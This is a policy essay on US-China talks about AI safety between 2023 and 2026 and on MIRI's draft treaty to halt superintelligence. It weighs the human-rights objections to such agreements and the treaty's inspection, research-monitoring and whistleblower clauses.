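| Lima, November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | Separate American and Chinese summaries | None in the AI passage |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Officials' statements afterward | None in the Chinese announcement of AI talks |
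| Washington, September 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | American and Chinese statements with different wording | None in the AI passages |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi | Remarks by the US treasury secretary | None reported |

### From Bletchley Park to Lima

The British government invited China to the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and some Conservatives objected. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She said that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that nobody should expect it to keep an agreement. Sunak answered that no serious strategy for AI could leave out one of the leading AI powers. China sent a vice-minister and joined the declaration, but it was not among the governments that agreed on the second day to work with companies on testing new models.

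In the Bletchley Declaration, the governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They also recognized that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed," but promised no specific action. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution at the UN General Assembly that called for protecting human rights throughout the life of an AI system, so it evidently accepts rights language that requires nothing specific of it.

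Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met at Woodside, California, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the White House summary mentioned the risks of advanced AI systems, while the vaguer Chinese summary listed AI alongside subjects such as counternarcotics. The White House also reported that Biden had raised abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong. Beijing still sent a delegation to the AI talks, so criticizing its repression did not prevent them.

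The US and China held their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), officials discussed the risks of AI, ways to govern it and its economic benefits. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the talks produced no joint statement or common project. One reason may be that one side sent political officials and the other sent technical ones, a mismatch that stalled the meeting, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

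In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter aisafetychina credits the Geneva talks with producing this statement, but that may overstate their role, since six months and much other diplomacy came in between. Like SALT I, the statement was meant to avoid a catastrophe and offered dissidents nothing. It was harder to verify than SALT I because it gave neither government anything to count to check compliance, and satellite images cannot show whether a human or a machine decides to launch a missile.

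### Trump and Xi's three meetings in 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risk for two years. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the announcement in two paragraphs and gives no agenda. aisafetychina quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the talks would be "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models" to non-state groups.

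The first session took place in September, during trade talks in New York. Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng the Chinese one, according to a state television report reprinted by the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). Negotiating AI safety alongside tariffs makes it easier for Beijing to ask for a commercial benefit in return for a safety promise. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks. So far Beijing does not seem to have won a concession on chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced AI chip China could buy.

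Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last day, the White House announced an AI agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government confirmed the agreement the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' versions. The American version sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents," while the Chinese version refers to an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents."

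The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and has told his government to say "super intelligence" instead. The White House said Xi had agreed to the new term, but the Chinese statement did not use it. The difference is trivial, but it shows how easily each government can describe the same agreement to suit itself when there is no joint text.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." He adds that nobody has explained what kind of incident would justify using it, or what each government would have to tell the other. A channel like this could prevent a war, though it would not stop anyone from building the AI system that caused the incident. If, for instance, a system built in one country attacked computers in the other, its makers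 could quickly say that they had not ordered the attack.

Both governments had promised another round of the dialogue for November, but it is unclear whether one took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the presidents' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had also taken the promised round to be the Shenzhen summit. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Afterward, Bessent described an understanding between the two presidents, but no session in which experts compared testing methods.

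The understanding was about military AI, and the public knows of it mainly from an interview Bessent gave to CNBC the next day. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions," and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. These promises differ, since a drone that picks its own target during a battle would break the first but might not break the others. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

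### Who speaks for China?

Critics of détente in the 1970s mostly argued about territory, such as the Baltic states, and about what the Soviet government owed its citizens. The current objection to AI agreements with China, such as a hotline for AI incidents, is about representation rather than territory. Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, makes this argument most fully.

*The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Wang, 2026) begins with a KPMG survey in 47 countries. In China, 69 percent of respondents said that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 percent in the United States. Wang thinks it would be a mistake for an American negotiator to conclude from this that Beijing's enthusiasm for AI reflects what its people want, because Chinese citizens who object to AI have few safe ways to say so.

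Her best example is Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2019 Lao criticized facial recognition in the city's subway. She later warned that a proposed national online ID system would greatly expand the state's control over people's lives. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her social media account, and state media attacked her. Wang also points out that the government has broken up the independent organizations and jailed many of the lawyers who might have turned private worries about AI into public pressure. Company founders are careful too. Jack Ma largely disappeared from public view for years after he criticized financial regulators.

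Wang concludes that negotiators who treat Beijing's priorities as all of China's concerns risk "reinforcing the very system that suppresses those voices." A week later, the Human Rights Foundation (HRF), a New York group that campaigns against dictatorships, took up her argument. HRF (2026) urged "clear-eyed caution" about American cooperation with China on AI and said that guardrails must not mean ignoring censorship and surveillance. Its statement relies on Wang's article, so it adds the group's support but no new evidence.

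This charge resembles the German dispute of 1963 more than the one over Helsinki. Schröder, the West German foreign minister, objected to anything that created a "second German voice," because he thought the East German government had no right to speak for the people it ruled. He could propose that the elected West German government speak for them instead, but Chinese citizens have no such alternative. Refusing to negotiate with Xi would leave nobody to represent China, and it would not make Lao Dongyan any freer to post.

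Wang is right that censorship makes it impossible to know how many Chinese people share Lao's worries. But censorship probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the KPMG survey, since people in democracies with emerging economies, such as India and Brazil, also tend to be more hopeful about AI than people in rich countries.

Wang also says that Beijing will come to the talks with a unified position, while American negotiators will face pressure from an open debate. The contrast holds for public debate, but Chinese ministries have their own interests. In 2023 the Carnegie Endowment advised Washington to follow the bureaucratic politics of AI inside the Chinese government, which would be of little use if all officials wanted the same thing.

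It is harder to say how a negotiation would reinforce the censorship. The Chinese police needed neither an AI agreement nor American approval to silence Lao. Wang names the risk but gives no case in which talks with foreigners made censorship worse.

An AI safety agreement could most plausibly legitimize the Chinese government through how it defines "AI safety." Wang explains that for Beijing the term includes ideological control and the security of the regime. Chinese law requires AI providers to uphold "core socialist values," and the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. If the two governments promised to "cooperate on AI safety" without defining the term, a Chinese regulator who ordered a company to stop its chatbot from discussing the Tiananmen massacre could claim to be carrying out an international agreement.

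The wording matters because of which officials China sends. The Chinese delegation in Geneva included the Cyberspace Administration of China, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024). This agency regulates AI and also runs much of the country's internet censorship. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that the agency also took part in an AI dialogue between British and Chinese officials in Beijing in May 2025. Washington cannot choose Beijing's delegates, but it can refuse to discuss chatbots' political answers with them and limit any exchange on testing to dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons.

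Wang's argument therefore applies most strongly to broad agreements. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons doesn't involve Chinese people's views on surveillance or their jobs, and it's hard to imagine a Chinese citizen objecting to it. A joint plan for "AI governance" would have to cover those subjects, and the Party alone would decide the Chinese position. The critics of the 1970s disliked narrow agreements because they left out the rights of citizens. If Wang is right, narrow agreements also have an advantage, because Beijing has to speak for its people on fewer subjects.

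### Cheating is a separate problem

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to AI agreements with China because it expects Beijing to cheat. If it is right, an agreement would not protect anyone, including Americans who don't care how China is governed. Truss conflated this objection with the complaint about state control in her letter to Sunak, as people often do. But Wang's criticism would apply even if China kept every promise, because an agreement could still present the Party's wishes as those of 1.4 billion people.

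The remedies are different too. Inspectors might catch a Chinese company hiding a dangerous model, but they would not give Chinese citizens a say in AI policy. Inviting independent Chinese scholars to advise on an agreement might help with Wang's problem but would not show what is running in a secret data center. The two problems overlap only where a cheating government depends on its employees being too frightened to report it. A Chinese AI engineer might keep quiet for the same reason as the Syrian chemists who knew about Assad's hidden weapons.

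The objection about cheating matters little for what the two governments have agreed so far. If Beijing failed to report an incident through the new channel, Washington would be roughly where it was before the channel existed. Cheating would matter much more if the United States had given up something in return, for instance by slowing its own AI companies.

### How Beijing presents the talks

Chinese officials and state media describe the talks mainly as a meeting of equals. In May, the foreign ministry's spokesman called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers." After the September session, the commerce ministry spoke of "mutual respect, peaceful coexistence, and win-win cooperation," according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as reported in The Express Tribune's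 *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

Before the Washington summit, Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought the Americans wanted AI talks because they were afraid of losing the race. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI, and said this would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Like the East German government in 1963, they were claiming foreign acceptance and foreign hostility at once. They could present an agreement signed by Trump as proof that China is too strong to ignore, and a refusal as an attempt to hold China back.

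After the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi's claim that "the people of both China and the United States" had welcomed the new relationship. Chinese citizens cannot vote Xi out for misjudging their views, and he has no standing to speak for Americans. Wang warns about this habit, although Xi was speaking of the whole relationship and not of AI in particular.

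All this is evidence that Beijing uses the talks to seek legitimacy abroad, but it doesn't show whether this works. Xinhua's English service, Global Times' English edition and similar outlets write largely for foreigners, not for the citizens the Party would need to persuade. The Chinese-language television report on the September session gave AI one sentence, after a list of tariff and investment questions. Viewers would have learned mainly that a vice premier had talked to a treasury secretary. The presidents' meetings offered much better pictures, but Chinese television would have shown those whatever the two men had said about AI.

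China is also building a role in AI diplomacy that doesn't depend on the United States. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters, and Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. According to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Such an organization could serve Beijing better than a summit, because it would bring ministers to China year after year and let the Party tell Chinese citizens that other countries look to it for leadership.

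Refusing a bilateral pact would not stop Beijing from presenting itself as the responsible government on AI, and might make that easier. Euronews summarized the two leaders' positions in Shenzhen in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Trump has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. His stance gives Chinese diplomats strong material for making their case. If the survey experiments with American respondents are a guide, offering to help with a global problem can improve a dictatorship's image almost as much as political reform at home.

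### Would a narrow deal add to China's standing?

Defenders of a pact answer that China already has about as much standing as other countries can give it. Unlike East Germany in 1963, it does not need a treaty to gain recognition. It has held a permanent seat on the UN Security Council since 1971, and it has the world's second-largest economy and some of the best AI companies.

The AI clauses added little to the September summit. Trump gave Xi a state visit, with tea at the White House. The two governments also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction and to send two pandas to an American zoo, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), which describes the visit as marked "more by pomp than substance." Xi would presumably have had the same tea and photographs without the AI passage in the American fact sheet. If meeting a US president helps a leader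 stay in power, the meeting itself has that effect, whatever the two leaders sign.

The defenders' argument has limits. The Soviet Union was also a recognized superpower in 1972, yet Brezhnev badly wanted American acceptance, so a government can want more standing even when it already has a great deal. A pact with only two parties would also mark China as one of the two countries that matter in AI, a newer claim to standing than its seat at the United Nations. Berkowitz similarly sees the September agreement as an acknowledgment that China is a serious competitor. Still, China would owe that position to its engineers, and American officials have already acknowledged it by restricting chip exports to China and talking constantly about beating it.

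The argument works for a shared alert channel or a limit that binds both countries. It works less well for anything that would give Beijing new authority. If the United States joined a world AI organization based in Shanghai and let it write the rules for testing models, the Party would gain a say over foreign AI companies, so the deal would not be narrow. The argument also fails for a government like North Korea's, which would gain a great deal from an American signature.

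Some other business at these summits deserves more moral scrutiny than the AI clauses. In Shenzhen, Xi also spoke about cooperation on sending illegal immigrants home. Some Chinese migrants have asked for asylum in the United States because they fear the Party. Returning them to please Beijing would be much closer to what Margalit condemned at Yalta than setting up a telephone line for AI accidents is.

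### Can the danger wait?

Kissinger argued that preventing nuclear war could not wait until the Soviet Union reformed, and defenders of AI talks say the same about China. Soviet history supports them on timing, since the government started freeing political prisoners in large numbers only in 1987, fifteen years after SALT I. The Chinese Communist Party shows no sign of starting. A country that put off all AI cooperation until China was free would probably face advanced AI without any agreement.

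But urgency justifies an agreement only if the agreement reduces the danger, and what Trump and Xi have agreed to reduces it very little. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Because the dialogue restrains nobody, its defenders can't justify it by the risk of human extinction, though they can argue that it has almost no downside and might lead to something better.

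Supporters of the talks can also point to what Washington learns. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials think the talks offer insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. But Beijing also learns about American advances and vulnerabilities, so this is a reason to talk only if both countries are safer when each knows more about the other. That seems likely for talks about how to stop a model from helping terrorists, and less likely for talks about how to break into a computer network.

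Wang writes that the dangers of advanced AI make some cooperation with Beijing "not only desirable but necessary," and the Human Rights Foundation also asks for caution rather than refusal. Wang therefore disagrees with the defenders about how American officials should negotiate, not whether they should. Officials could meet much of her objection by writing "the Chinese government" instead of "China" and by defining AI safety as the prevention of specific disasters. They could also ask people like Lao Dongyan for their views, if they can do so without endangering them. In Libya, Eljahmi's conversation with an American diplomat became one of the charges against him.

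## A proposed treaty to halt superintelligence: new powers for rulers, new openings for citizens

The AI agreements that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 limit neither country's AI companies. A pact that did limit them would have to let each government check what the other's data centers and researchers were doing. Such a pact could change how a dictatorship treats its citizens far more than a summit could, because it would give the police new powers and might give citizens a new way to expose their government.

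The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles that would stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues admitted that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign it.

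### What the draft would require

The draft bans superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can tell in advance how much training would produce such a system, so the draft limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times that much. For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to submit their code and data for review and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller projects would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to them.

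The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to sit in a facility open to inspectors. Governments would have 120 days to register these clusters and would update the register every 90 days. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a smaller cluster would be of little use for secretly breaking the ban. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

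On recent trends, better methods cut the computation needed to train an equally capable model by about two thirds each year. The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways of spreading training across many small sites. Each government would assign an agency to keep in touch with researchers and punish banned work. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organizations.

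The United States and China would run all this through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto. Other countries could join the treaty but would have no vote at first. Taiwan could declare itself bound without becoming a party, which would avoid the dispute over recognition that troubled the 1963 test ban. Taiwan already says it is bound by the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, although it no longer counts as a party.

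MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests reaching the full treaty in stages. Early stages include secure channels between senior officials and a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles one of these steps, but the limits on training are still a long way off.

### Why MIRI thinks a halt is less dangerous

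Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the treaty's centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers. They think the current path is much worse. If a company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would command it, and they might use it to rule permanently. To prevent abuse, they suggest shared international controls, narrow legal powers and transparency.

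This is a good reason to fear the race, but it doesn't address the worry about China's police. The permanent dictatorship MIRI fears may never happen, while the treaty would give the police new powers as soon as it took effect, and China has no independent courts to keep those powers narrow. Most of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite for controlling research are American. In one, the US government sued in 1979 to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, an outcome a Chinese editor could not expect.

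A treaty could therefore make a worldwide dictatorship less likely and still help the Chinese Communist Party control its own citizens. Someone who thinks superintelligence is close should probably accept that trade. But much of the harm comes from clauses that aren't necessary for the halt.

### How the terms could entrench the Party

Inside China, a duty to watch AI researchers would mainly give the police a better excuse for what they can already do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical researchers worldwide. But millions of people have basic AI skills, and the draft extends monitoring to people in "adjacent areas" of research. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that penalties may need to be severe and suggest that governments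 consider treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. A prosecutor could use that charge to jail a troublesome programmer, and foreign governments would find it harder to protest than a charge of subversion.

The draft could do more damage outside China. Chinese officials would help interview researchers in other countries. An engineer who had left Hangzhou for a laboratory in California might have to answer their questions while her parents still lived in China. An American official could sit in on the interview but could not protect her parents. The treaty's technical body would also have to give Beijing everything it learned, including reports on researchers abroad. These clauses come close to the kind that Margalit condemned, because they would commit other governments to helping the Chinese police.

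Beijing would also gain a veto over training in other countries. The draft lets either government's inspectors refuse a project that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and does not specify the grounds for refusal. If Tibetan exiles wanted to train a model to help people get around censorship, a Chinese inspector could stop them. This new power has nothing to do with preventing extinction and is the sort that concerns Buchanan.

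A long treaty could also give Washington a stake in the Party's survival. Inspectors in Syria needed Assad's cooperation for about nine months, but this treaty has no end date. If the Chinese government collapsed, American officials might worry about who would take over its data centers. They already worry similarly about China's nuclear weapons, so the treaty would probably add only a little to their fear of a collapse. Scher and colleagues propose discouraging withdrawal with switches that would let each government permanently disable the other's chips. Such a switch would also make Washington less dependent on whoever governed in Beijing.

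### Safety techniques that also serve censorship

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that some safety techniques have other uses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they rated highly. Raters can use this method to teach a model to refuse to help build a bomb, or to praise the Party.

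Withholding this technique would achieve nothing now, because Chinese companies already use it. New methods are a more serious concern. A better way to make a model obey its developer would help prevent accidents, but it would also help a Chinese company enforce the Party's line. Testing methods have the same problem. A Chinese standard issued in 2025 requires developers to test models on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including political ones.

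RAND recommends focusing on subjects such as incident reporting, which all three of China's existing AI regulations already require in some form. Its main concern is that technical cooperation would make Chinese AI more capable, but the advice is also useful to people worried about repression. MIRI's draft does not require sharing safety techniques, so the risk would come from joint research that governments might start during a halt.

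### Would the limits reach the police?

A cap on AI might at least deny the Party better tools of repression, depending on which tools it already has.

*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes how Chinese authorities use AI in policing, courts and prisons. The Human Rights Foundation paid for the study, which draws largely on Chinese procurement documents, company material and official announcements. Hangzhou announced in February 2025 that it had added DeepSeek-R1 to its "City Brain," a system that combines data from across the city and that the police also use. In Shanghai, the 206 System software helps prosecutors and judges decide whom to arrest and who should get a suspended sentence. It weighs more than 50 factors, including a suspect's job and assets, and defense lawyers cannot examine how it works. Fujian's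 prison administration said it was using DeepSeek to profile prisoners from their communications and family background.

Ryan and colleagues caution that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate what these systems can do. But the draft wouldn't restrict the systems even if they all worked as advertised. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much training as the draft would allow for a new model, but it already exists, so the police could keep using it. Large police clusters could stay where they were if the government registered them and let inspectors monitor them. The inspectors would check only that nobody was training a forbidden model. The draft also encourages research on specific applications that don't make AI more capable in general, and face recognition would probably qualify.

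New tools could also fit under the limits. Commercial language models handle Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean badly, so a state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is building its own, partly to monitor what people say online. Under the draft, it could adapt an existing model with up to 10²² FLOP of extra training without telling anyone. That is about one three-hundredth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained V3 on nearly 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the laboratory could train a model of V3's size on roughly 50 billion tokens, which is probably far more Uyghur text than anyone has collected.

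The cap would matter more for tools that don't exist yet. Chinese companies still pay people to catch satire and coded political language that their software misses. In a sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, the most common salary for this work was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month ($420 to $840). Ryan and colleagues expect better AI to replace many of these workers. A halt in 2025 might have kept more of them necessary, but models have improved a great deal since then. The police would keep whatever models existed when the treaty took effect, so each year of delay makes the cap less useful against repression.

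The cap would not remove the censorship inside Chinese models that people use abroad, either. Wang (2026) explains in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that Chinese developers must keep politically sensitive material out of training data and filter what their models say. By one measure, Chinese models accounted for more than half of global AI use in February 2026. A Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Beijing's views about China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government. The draft treaty would still let developers retrain such models, but Wang reports that some firms tried to remove the bias from a DeepSeek model and failed.

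### What foreign inspectors could see

Foreign inspectors would be a bigger change for China than the cap. American officials would regularly visit Chinese data centers, and some might work inside AI companies as auditors. But under the draft, challenge inspectors, who visit suspected sites at short notice, could pass on only information relevant to the treaty. If they found a police surveillance program, they would have to keep it confidential. The more secret facilities could also have fewer visits and rely on automated monitoring.

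The main benefit for citizens would be a lawful reason to talk to a foreign official. Eljahmi had no such protection in Libya, but a Chinese engineer who answered an inspector's questions would be doing what her government had agreed to.

### An engineer who wants to report a breach

Suppose an engineer in Hangzhou discovers that her employer is training a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in an unregistered data center. The draft treaty protects employees who report hidden chips or banned training in good faith. China would have promised not to dismiss her, prosecute her or stop her from traveling, and the same promise would cover relatives her report put at risk. Her employer could not enforce a confidentiality agreement against her. Other governments would offer her family asylum and travel documents.

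If the company were hiding the project from Beijing, she might be fairly safe, because the central government would want to know. But local officials who relied on the company for jobs and tax revenue might try to silence her. The harder case is a secret project that Beijing itself has ordered.

She could not safely use China's own reporting channel, since the officials who read her message might answer to the people running the project. She could write anonymously to the treaty's technical body, which would have to protect her identity. But the same article of the draft requires the body to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, unfiltered, and does not say which rule comes first. Even without her name, the details might give her away if only a dozen people knew about the data center. After the 2022 protests against Covid lockdowns, the police managed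 to trace and visit even people who had covered their faces and never spoken to an officer.

She would do better to tell the Americans directly, which the draft also protects. They would have to report the secret training to the technical body but could leave her name out. She would have difficulty reaching an American official alone, because the draft allows a researcher's own government to supervise interviews.

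If her message got through, Washington could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council agreed, China would have to open the site within 24 hours, but China could veto the request. A veto would look very suspicious, and Washington could respond with sanctions. The draft also allows an attack on the data center in an emergency. So her report might well expose the project even if no inspector got inside.

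It might not save her. The police could arrest her for leaking state secrets and say the case had nothing to do with the treaty. The draft counts retaliation as a violation, but the Executive Council decides whether one has occurred, and China could veto that finding too. The offer of asylum would help only if she could get out of China. In 2012 the activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and reached the US embassy in Beijing, and China let him leave for the United States after several weeks. A court later jailed his nephew, who had fought with officials searching for Chen.

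Still, she would have one advantage over Liu Xiaobo. Western governments that wanted Beijing's help on other problems had reasons to stop raising his case, but Washington would have a selfish reason to keep asking about this engineer, because it would need to know what she had seen to judge whether China was cheating.

### Clauses worth adding

Several changes would help her without committing China to free speech or fair elections. The simplest is to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the rule that Beijing receives everything. If the danger allowed, inspectors could also wait to act on a tip until their next routine visit nearby, so that their arrival would not reveal that someone had talked.

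Interviews should be private, and inspectors should choose people at random. If only volunteers met inspectors, the police would have a list of suspects. In 2002, UN Security Council Resolution 1441 let weapons inspectors question Iraqis in private, inside or outside the country. But many Iraqi scientists insisted on having a witness or a tape recorder, presumably because they feared the consequences of going without one. Making private interviews a routine duty for everyone would reduce that fear but not remove it, since the police could still question people afterward.

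The treaty could also give inspectors the right to meet any researcher on the monitoring list within, say, three days. The draft already lets foreign officials track where these researchers work. The list could help the police, but with this right added, it would also make it harder for a researcher to disappear unnoticed.

Each government should be able to demand some inspections that the other cannot veto. Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Inspections are much weaker under a council of two governments that can each veto them.

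Other changes would limit what Beijing gains. Its officials should not interview people who have left China, and neither government should use information gathered under the treaty to prosecute other offenses. Inspectors should be able to refuse a training project only on the grounds that it might contribute to a catastrophe. That last rule would also stop Washington from citing human rights to block a model for surveilling Uyghurs, but most such models would be too small to need approval.

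Finally, both governments should publish the treaty and post the reporting rules in every registered facility. Soviet citizens could quote the Helsinki Final Act because their newspapers had printed it.

### What Beijing would probably refuse

Beijing would almost certainly reject a general rights clause in a binding AI treaty. Wang notes that in September 2024 China did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention, which covers human rights and democracy, and that it declined to endorse a statement on military AI that dozens of countries supported. China's AI governance proposals stress national sovereignty and omit free expression.

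Beijing would probably also resist private interviews, inspections it could not veto, and any promise to let whistleblowers leave. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that paying whistleblowers might look like paying citizens to betray their country, and Beijing would surely say the same about asylum. It should find inspectors who only count chips easier to accept, since it already admits international inspectors to some nuclear and chemical plants.

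The US government might balk too, because the same clauses would protect an American engineer who took evidence of a secret Pentagon project to Beijing and let Chinese inspectors privately question staff at American laboratories.

If negotiators had to concede something, they could drop the asylum clause first, because the United States can shelter a defector without a treaty. A 1949 law allowed it to admit up to a hundred a year, along with their immediate families. Negotiators should hold out longer for private interviews and inspections without a veto. If a government refused both, the other would have to rely on satellites, intercepted messages and people brave enough to talk without protection, and it would be hard to trust such a treaty to prevent a catastrophe.
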